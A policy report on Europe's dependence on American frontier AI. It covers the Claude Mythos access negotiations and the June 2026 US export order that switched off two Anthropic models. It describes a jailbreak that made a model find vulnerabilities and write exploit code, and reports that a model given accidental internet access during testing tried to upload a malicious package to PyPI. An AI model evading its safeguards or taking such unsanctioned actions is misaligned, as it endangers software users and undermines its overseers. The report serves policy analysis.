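# European technological sovereignty in AI and the safety of American frontier models

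## Europe's dependence on American AI models and what sovereignty means

Most of the artificial intelligence that Europeans use comes from companies outside Europe, above all from the United States. European officials have worried about this for years, at first mainly for economic reasons. During 2026, safety and security became central to the debate. An American developer held back a model that European authorities wanted to test, a US government order led the same developer to switch off two models worldwide, and AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' computers. European governments began to cite such episodes as reasons to build AI at home. Whether they are good reasons depends on what Europe gets from America and what people mean by "sovereignty".

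### Frontier models and how Europeans get them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, draft a contract and search computer code for security holes. Developers train a model on large computing clusters by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

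As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France.

Most Europeans use the American models through hosted access, meaning over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The weights stay on those computers, so the operator can change the model, refuse a customer or stop the service. It can also fix the model for every user at once, for example after someone finds a jailbreak, a way to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent.

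Some customers want to use American models on servers in Europe so that their data stays under European rules. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that keeping data in the country still leaves customers dependent on foreign cloud services and models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that, under the June 2026 order, customers who reached the affected models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. That duty applied wherever the servers were located.

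With an open-weight model, the user holds a copy that nobody can recall. Running it requires powerful hardware, though. Kimi K3, for example, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also point out that users can remove the safeguards, and that the producer or its government may withhold the next generation. They advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open.

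### The layers of dependence

A model is only the top of a long supply chain. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) divides that chain into 26 components. Five broad layers are enough to show Europe's position: chips, data centres, cloud services, models and security knowledge.

**Chips.** Nvidia, an American company, dominates the processors that train and run AI, and the EU has no considerable share of that market, according to *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, The Innovator's article about the report of the same name by Moës and colleagues. Europe's great strength is in the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML takes about 78% of global revenue from lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it is the only maker of the kind that the most advanced chips require. American chip designers also depend on foreign suppliers. They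 rely on Asian factories and memory, and those factories rely on foreign equipment, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, China 14% and the EU nearly 5%, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that its source, a public dataset, covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines, so the ratio is rough. The gap is smaller in hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that cloud companies run), where the United States has 54% of the world's capacity and the EU 15%. Catching up is slow partly because new data centres in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, The Innovator reports.

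**Cloud.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. Customers also cannot easily leave. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), moving an essential service involves rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring systems, rebuilding whatever the customer had fine-tuned, and retraining staff.

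The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China, according to an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. An older count by Negele and colleagues includes three "notable" models from Europe in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. They leave out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

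**Security knowledge.** Somebody has to find out what a new model can do, including which security flaws it can find in software that European hospitals and power companies run, preferably before attackers do. Market share can't measure this kind of knowledge, so public budgets are the closest substitute. Negele and colleagues report that the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, began with €46 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began with £100 million (about €113 million). The AI Office has legal powers to demand information from developers, but no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states. The gap showed in July 2026, when the Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*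 (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the plan offered mostly recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models.

### From competitiveness to independence

EU policy on this dependence predates the incidents of 2026 and began as a way to promote economic growth. In early 2024 the Commission proposed "AI factories", which give start-ups and smaller firms time on public supercomputers. EPC's *AI Act Policy Brief* (2024) records that the aims already included both competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

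In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report to the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*. It opens with Europe's slow growth and its widening productivity gap with the United States. Draghi regarded the cloud market as lost but AI as still open, according to *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* (Kroet, 2024). American developers had made 73% of foundation models since 2017 and Chinese developers 15%, and Draghi warned that Europe risked complete dependence on foreign AI models, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He also complained that only 11% of EU companies had adopted AI.

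In April 2025 the Commission responded with plans for up to five AI gigafactories, EU-backed computing sites large enough to train very large models, each with the power of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. By September its language was stronger. In *State of the Union 2025*, her annual address to the European Parliament, Commission President von der Leyen (2025) called for "Europe's Independence Moment" and said, "A European AI is essential for our future independence." She also said that other powers turn dependencies into weapons. In her passage on AI, she cites industry, health care and defence, and mentions no fault in American models. The Commission had therefore reached its conclusion before the safety failures of 2026 that now support it. The later argument from those failures may still be right, but this timing is a reason to check whether each incident adds anything to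 the case.

The Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread AI through European industry, followed a month later. EU AI Policy Monitor's *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem* notes that the strategy named "external dependencies of the AI stack", which the Commission's account a year earlier had not analysed. France, Germany and the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to develop more capable and more reliable models. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* supports the plan but calls proper implementation the real challenge. The Commission could build on two years of such plans when, in June 2026, it proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty requirements for public purchases of cloud and AI services.

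### Choosing a technology and making it at home

Von der Leyen's sentence conflates technological sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Technological sovereignty is the ability to choose, run, inspect and replace a technology without another state's permission. Self-sufficiency is the stronger aim of producing the technology at home.

Most writers on the subject defend sovereignty only in this weaker sense. At a conference in the Netherlands, Nigel Shadbolt, a British government adviser, described it as "having the ability to make a choice" (Shao 2026, *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty*). In World Summit AI's *Europe's Real AI Sovereignty Playbook*, Nick Moës, the lead author on the supply-chain study, rejects the idea that Europe must build every layer itself and talks instead of Europe setting its own terms. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique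 sélective*, looks for a path between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal.

Europe can control the AI models it uses without building them, or the reverse. A regional government that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers can choose, examine and replace that model, though nobody in Europe made it. Conversely, if a European company trains a model but serves it only from an American cloud, the cloud provider can shut it off. Control also costs much less than building frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running capable models on sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Competing at the frontier costs billions, and the amount rises every year.

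"Sovereignty" is also used more loosely to include access to models that others control. In July 2026 the AI Office published the views of more than 100 experts, who wanted the EU to strengthen its ability to "access, select, control, and benefit from" frontier models, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). A treaty or contract that guarantees Europeans the use of an American model may be extremely valuable, but that use still depends on American permission, so it is better called secure access than sovereignty. The experts had a good reason to include access, because they judged weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. If they are right, a government may lose capability when it gains control over its AI.

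### Two risks with different remedies

Supply risk is the risk that a foreign company or government withdraws or restricts a model that Europeans rely on. A government might do so through an export control, which legally restricts giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Model risk is the risk that a model causes harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts in ways nobody intended.

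Suppose a hospital group uses an American model to look for weaknesses in its own software. If the US government cuts off access, the hospital needs a replacement, either from a second supplier or an open-weight model on a machine it controls. If criminals use the same American model to break into the hospital, a replacement does not help, because the hospital's choice of model does not affect which one the attackers use. Faster patching, better safeguards at the developer, and testing before release do help. A European model that was equally good at hacking would not reduce this second risk, and could increase it if its developer published the weights, since nobody can recall them.

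Organisations also do not need to own a frontier model to contain AI agents that act in ways their operators did not intend. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and they note that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers.

The risks do interact. A jailbreak reportedly prompted the June 2026 order, so Washington's concern about model risk led to a loss of supply in Europe. Attackers could still use other models, so defenders who lose access face both problems at once. The remedies are still separate, because a spare model restores the service but only work on safeguards deals with the jailbreak. This distinction fits the procedure in CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), which recommends that policymakers name the particular threat they care about most, estimate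 how likely and how costly it is, and only then choose a proportionate measure.

The EU's existing institutions deal mostly with model risk. The European Files' *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe's potential* (2025) explains that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes stricter rules where the risk is higher. The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and gives their providers extra safety duties, which the AI Office enforces. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the possible victims of AI-enabled attacks. The July 2026 plan gave it the job of issuing guidance on these attacks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. None of this obliges an American company, or the American government,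 to keep a model available.

### The argument for building European AI, step by step

Politicians usually go from "foreign models are unsafe or unreliable" to "Europe should build its own" in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. European governments, companies and essential services need frontier models, or soon will.
2. The strongest of these models come from American companies, which are subject to American law.
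3. The models have proved unsafe, because they cause harm, or unreliable, because someone can withdraw them.
4. Europeans cannot solve the problem well enough by other means, such as regulation, testing, contracts, diplomacy, better security or open-weight models from elsewhere.
5. A model built in Europe would not have the fault in question, or would have less of it.
6. Europe can build such a model at a bearable cost, soon enough, and close enough to the frontier to do the work.
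7. Therefore Europe should build its own.

An incident in the news is evidence for step 3 and sometimes step 4. The other steps need separate support, and people who take AI seriously dispute several of them.

Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* disputes the opening premise, that Europe needs access to proprietary frontier models whatever the price. She says this consensus formed within weeks and depends on a chain of assumptions about AI, economics and geopolitics. If those turn out false, she argues, Europe will have spent billions and deepened its dependence on three American cloud companies. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent project by a group of experts, accepts that Europe needs frontier AI but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models, because a European frontier project would cost so much. It treats step 4 as the weak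 one, since bargaining might be enough to secure access.

Step 5 combines two claims, one about supply and one about safety. A European model has an obvious advantage on supply, since Washington cannot simply order a European company to switch it off, although it can still restrict the supply of chips. The safety claim needs evidence from tests of actual models that European developers make safer ones. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, has published the view that Europe may gain an edge by designing trust, safety and accountability into AI, but this is a statement of intent about institutions.

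The sources disagree about how feasible sovereignty is. The AI Office's experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive, and an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. Yet the computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best. That may be enough for a government that wants a fallback in case it loses access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a model would handle much routine security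 work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, but they call it "a floor, not parity" against attackers who have this year's model.

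## Claude Mythos and Europe's wait for access, April to September 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest known model for finding security holes in software, and no EU institution could use it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave a few dozen organisations, most of them American, access so that they could repair their software first. ENISA did not begin testing a Mythos model until September. European officials rightly took the wait as evidence of dependence on America, but it is less clear whether a European model would have solved the problem.

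### What the model could do

To attack software, someone usually has to find a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code, and then write an exploit, which uses the mistake to crash a machine or take it over. Few people have the skill to do both, so many flaws go unnoticed for years.

Mythos Preview could do both, mostly without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used it in the weeks before the launch to find thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system chosen for firewalls because of its reputation for security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run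 five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three projects have since fixed these flaws.

Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the components of an attack and join them into a complete chain.

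Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, reached a similar view. In its evaluation, which OODA Loop reposted, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. The testers had given it network access and told it to attack, so the evaluation measured its ability rather than its inclination to attack. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts the model's success rate on the institute's expert-level tasks at over 70%.

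Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, made the same connection when she spoke to members of the European Parliament in May. Any company that builds an excellent coding model, in Europe or elsewhere, will therefore probably get a capable hacking model as well.

### The case for restricting it

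A public release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day, with thousands of flaws still unfixed. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It reported the flaws it found to the software's maintainers. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

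Anthropic could instead have released the model with safeguards against helping attackers. But the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. These are especially difficult to build for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. For example, a bank's security team and a thief would both want to know where the bank's login page is weak.

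The restriction could only gain time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Checking, reporting and repairing flaws had by then become slower than finding them.

The safety case was good, but its weak point was that a private company decided who counted as a defender. CEPS objects that the earliest access went to "the players already large enough to be in the room". Anthropic responded by widening the programme. On 2 June it announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and said it had looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million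 people. Choosing partners this way is defensible, but it favours big software suppliers over a regional hospital or a national cybersecurity agency.

### Eight weeks of asking

The Commission and Anthropic began talks soon after the launch. They held four or five meetings but made little progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. During these weeks, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also demanded access, after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. The central bank called euro-area banks together to discuss what this meant for them.

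Relations were poor by early May. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Sioli confirmed that the AI Office's talks had not led to access.

Other speakers at the hearing were calmer. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI "is not security's doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, did not want the debate to focus only on Mythos and urged governments to get the basics right. Six of the 27 member states had still not turned NIS2, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, into national law.

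Around 11 May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that, like Mythos, could find and exploit vulnerabilities. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Europe thus had an offer from a second supplier about five weeks after the Mythos launch, and ENISA did later receive OpenAI's models. Competition between American companies had weakened Anthropic's control over Europe's access to such models much faster than any European development project could have. But it did not reduce the American government's power over that access, because its orders bind both companies.

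Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to meet Anthropic on Thursday 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to join. The Next Web attributes the offer to combined pressure from ministers, the central bank and the Commission. That is plausible, but Anthropic announced its 150 new partners on 2 June and may already have been planning to admit foreign organisations.

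### Fourteen weeks of settling terms

An ENISA spokesperson said of Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos, "It’s been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández reports that a person close to the talks told the news agency Agence Europe the two sides needed a framework for "secure access".

Neither side published the disputed terms, but heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that they were discussing how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. Hosted access raises a security concern because a sensitive system's code leaves the agency that scans it, and the list of vulnerabilities is produced outside the agency. Anthropic was also concerned that anyone who stole a partner's login could use the model for attacks. It required all new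 partners to meet its security requirements before they got access.

The US government then interrupted the talks. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Mythos 5, the successor that the company had released to selected partners that month. Two weeks later Washington allowed Anthropic to restore access only for certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA still had no access after Washington lifted the remaining restrictions. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes months of intense negotiation over how much the agency would be allowed to do with the model.

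On 10 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a better model, Mythos 5.1, which it had launched on 1 September for a group of verified organisations that did not include ENISA.

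Press accounts differ on the length of the delay because they count from different events. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months, roughly the time since the April launch. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three, from the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic's initial reluctance explains only the first eight weeks after the April launch. About two-thirds of the time between the launch and the September announcement passed after the company had agreed to provide access.

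BDM also attributes ENISA's access to Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. This is probably wrong, because Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and the Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand access. But the Commission had held that power since 2 August, and Anthropic's negotiators would have known it.

It is unclear how much Washington influenced the wait before 12 June. Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials from the start. In its April announcement, it offered to help "local, state, and federal representatives" and mentioned America's allies, but named no European institution. It also wrote that the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, software maintainers and the US government. This shows that Anthropic consulted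 US officials, but not that they blocked the EU's access in April or May, although they plainly did so in June.

### The Commission's plan for AI hacking tools

"Let’s not forget that Mythos is not one off," Regnier said when the offer to ENISA became known. The Commission set out its response on 7 July in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission has adopted the plan, but as a communication, a statement of policy that creates no legal duties. Several of its measures deal directly with the problems of the spring:

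| Measure | What it should do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Set criteria for which European organisations should get restricted models, and plan for the loss of a model | Late 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | Let authorities and operators of essential services try AI security tools on simulated systems | Late 2026 |
| Open-source campaign | Find sponsors who help volunteer projects to repair critical software | First pilot in late 2026 |
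| EU evaluation capacity | Test models independently, including for hacking ability | 2027 |

In the plan, the Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access. It complains that they rarely explain who qualifies or how they decide. The blueprint is meant to fill that gap, but it "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so a developer can ignore it. In practice, it would help by settling beforehand which European bodies are eligible and what security they must have. ENISA had to work out such terms with Anthropic while waiting for access.

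Participants in the testing platform bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so the platform does not help an organisation that a developer has turned away. The European Commission would also explore buying access jointly with member states. Its web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still describes the blueprint and the platform as future work, though the wording may date from July.

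In the plan, the Commission also says that the EU "must develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". It puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which could come from public money. By comparison, it counts €200 million of EU research money for AI security tools up to the end of the current budget period. It argues that failing to build frontier AI may cost Europe more than building it, but gives no estimate.

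### What European defenders lost

The Next Web argues that each day without Mythos's findings kept European agencies from checking their own systems or beginning repairs. This overstates the problem because it equates access to the model with access to its findings. When Anthropic or a partner finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers repair it and anyone in Europe can install the update. Partners share what they can, but nothing in Anthropic's description of Glasswing entitles one partner to see another's unrepaired flaws. ENISA would probably not have received the full list of flaws even if it had joined in April.

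European defenders lost the chance to point the model at their own code. A bank's in-house payment software or a ministry's old database has no American maintainer who will scan it, and an attacker with a similar model could examine any parts within reach. Authorities also had to plan for a danger they could not measure themselves. These losses are real but hard to quantify. De Vries pointed out that weaker models could find some of the same flaws. Many organisations were already slow to install available fixes, and a faster answer from Anthropic would have done little for a hospital that takes six months to install an update. The Commission itself calls applying fixes the greater challenge.

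### Whether a European model would have fixed it

If a European company had built a model as good as Mythos, ENISA could have dealt with a supplier subject to EU law. The episode is therefore a sound argument for European AI as far as supply is concerned, provided that Europe could build such a model in time.

The case for European sovereignty does not extend to safety. A European developer with the same model would have faced the same choice in April between releasing it to everyone and limiting it to a few chosen defenders. A French company might well have put European agencies first, but someone would still have had to choose between an Estonian power company and a Spanish bank, and decide whether to give the Americans access. European authorities would still have needed to test Mythos because attackers might obtain it.

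The Commission is supporting the development of an advanced open-source European model, yet it warns in its plan that improving open-source models will put frontier hacking abilities within reach of criminals. It also urges defenders to start using open models now, which is sensible because criminals already can. But a Mythos-class European model would probably have to be restricted at first.

Private efforts were at an early stage. The Next Web writes that the bank BNP Paribas and Mistral had begun to develop a European alternative to Mythos. heise describes only an expanded partnership in which the bank prepares for a new generation of powerful cyber models.

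### A right of access, or the means to test

A legal right to access would have helped during the first eight weeks, but the Commission has only been able to demand access to evaluate a model since August. In May, Regnier said the Commission would use this power for Mythos if needed. The Next Web writes that the AI Act has no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model with European regulators, which was true in practice during the spring but no longer is.

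Access for evaluation only lets officials judge how dangerous a model is and whether its developer has taken adequate precautions. A water company, for example, would still be unable to use the model to find vulnerabilities in its own software. Requiring developers to give companies that access would take a different and more intrusive law, which the Commission's plan does not propose, and a developer could respond by keeping its best models out of Europe. No European law could have made Anthropic disobey Washington in June, either.

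Better testing capacity looks more useful for the problem Europe had in April. Britain's institute examined Mythos Preview without a British model to bargain with. It had staff who had been measuring AI's hacking abilities since 2023, and a developer benefits from giving such people access. One case cannot prove that expertise secures access, and Britain's close security relationship with the United States may have mattered as much. Still, the EU was badly placed to offer similar expertise. According to the Commission, most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials inside the AI Office thought it understaffed. CEPS wants the office to be able to evaluate hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports.

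Events in September gave that demand some support. BDM reports that, as ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic published an evaluation in which a misconfigured test had let the model reach the open internet. The model then tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers worldwide install software. Anthropic disclosed this problem itself, but an outside tester would give Europeans a way to learn of such behaviour when a developer misses it or keeps quiet. They would need that just as much if the developer were in Paris. The Commission expects its evaluation capacity to start work in 2027.

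## The US order that switched off Anthropic's top models in June 2026

ENISA was still negotiating with Anthropic when the US government showed that the company's agreement might not be enough. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for every customer, including Americans, and the government took 18 days to lift its controls fully. The order proved that supply risk is real, but there is less evidence that Washington would cut off AI to put pressure on Europe.

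### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

The government's letter reached Anthropic on Friday at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, 11:21 p.m. in Brussels. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes an order to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreigners access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried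 by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. So it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

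Uppsala University (2026) describes ENISA as having access to Mythos 5 before the order, but the agency had only Anthropic's offer to lose.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 point out vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

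Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case from remarks by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, that the company refused, and that the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. In his letter, Lutnick raised a different concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

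Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would stop across the industry.

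Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, although most of the published evidence is its own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The Kimi K2.7 result particularly weakens Lutnick's reasoning, because if a Chinese model could do the same thing, the ban did not keep that ability from Chinese military intelligence. Officials may also have worried that worse jailbreaks would follow, but they published no evidence of one.

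Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. Either way, Europeans lost access to the models because of a dispute between Washington and one American company in which they had no part.

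### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technical knowledge companies need a licence to send abroad. It usually does this through public rules, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation.

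Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls unprecedented. That included foreigners in the United States, where the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

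Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a rule against military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for barring Belgian civilians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

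It is unclear whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export at all. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** They are the technology itself, so export law fits them well. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.
- **The answers.** Some might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks.
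- **Access to the running model.** This is the hardest to fit into the law, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible, but the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a model as a release of its technology. The government could answer that foreign laboratories train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. But the essay points out that people can also reverse-engineer source code from finished software, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished software.

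On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department to question what they called a significant new application of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued five days later. Even a victory in an American court would give Europeans little lasting protection, because Congress could grant any power the court found missing, and the House has already voted for a version of it.

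### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June, a second letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored them the next day, although customers of the big cloud platforms had to wait longer for Fable 5.

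In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an 18-day ban.

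Anthropic also committed to give the US government early access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. In the final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter gives customers no protection either.

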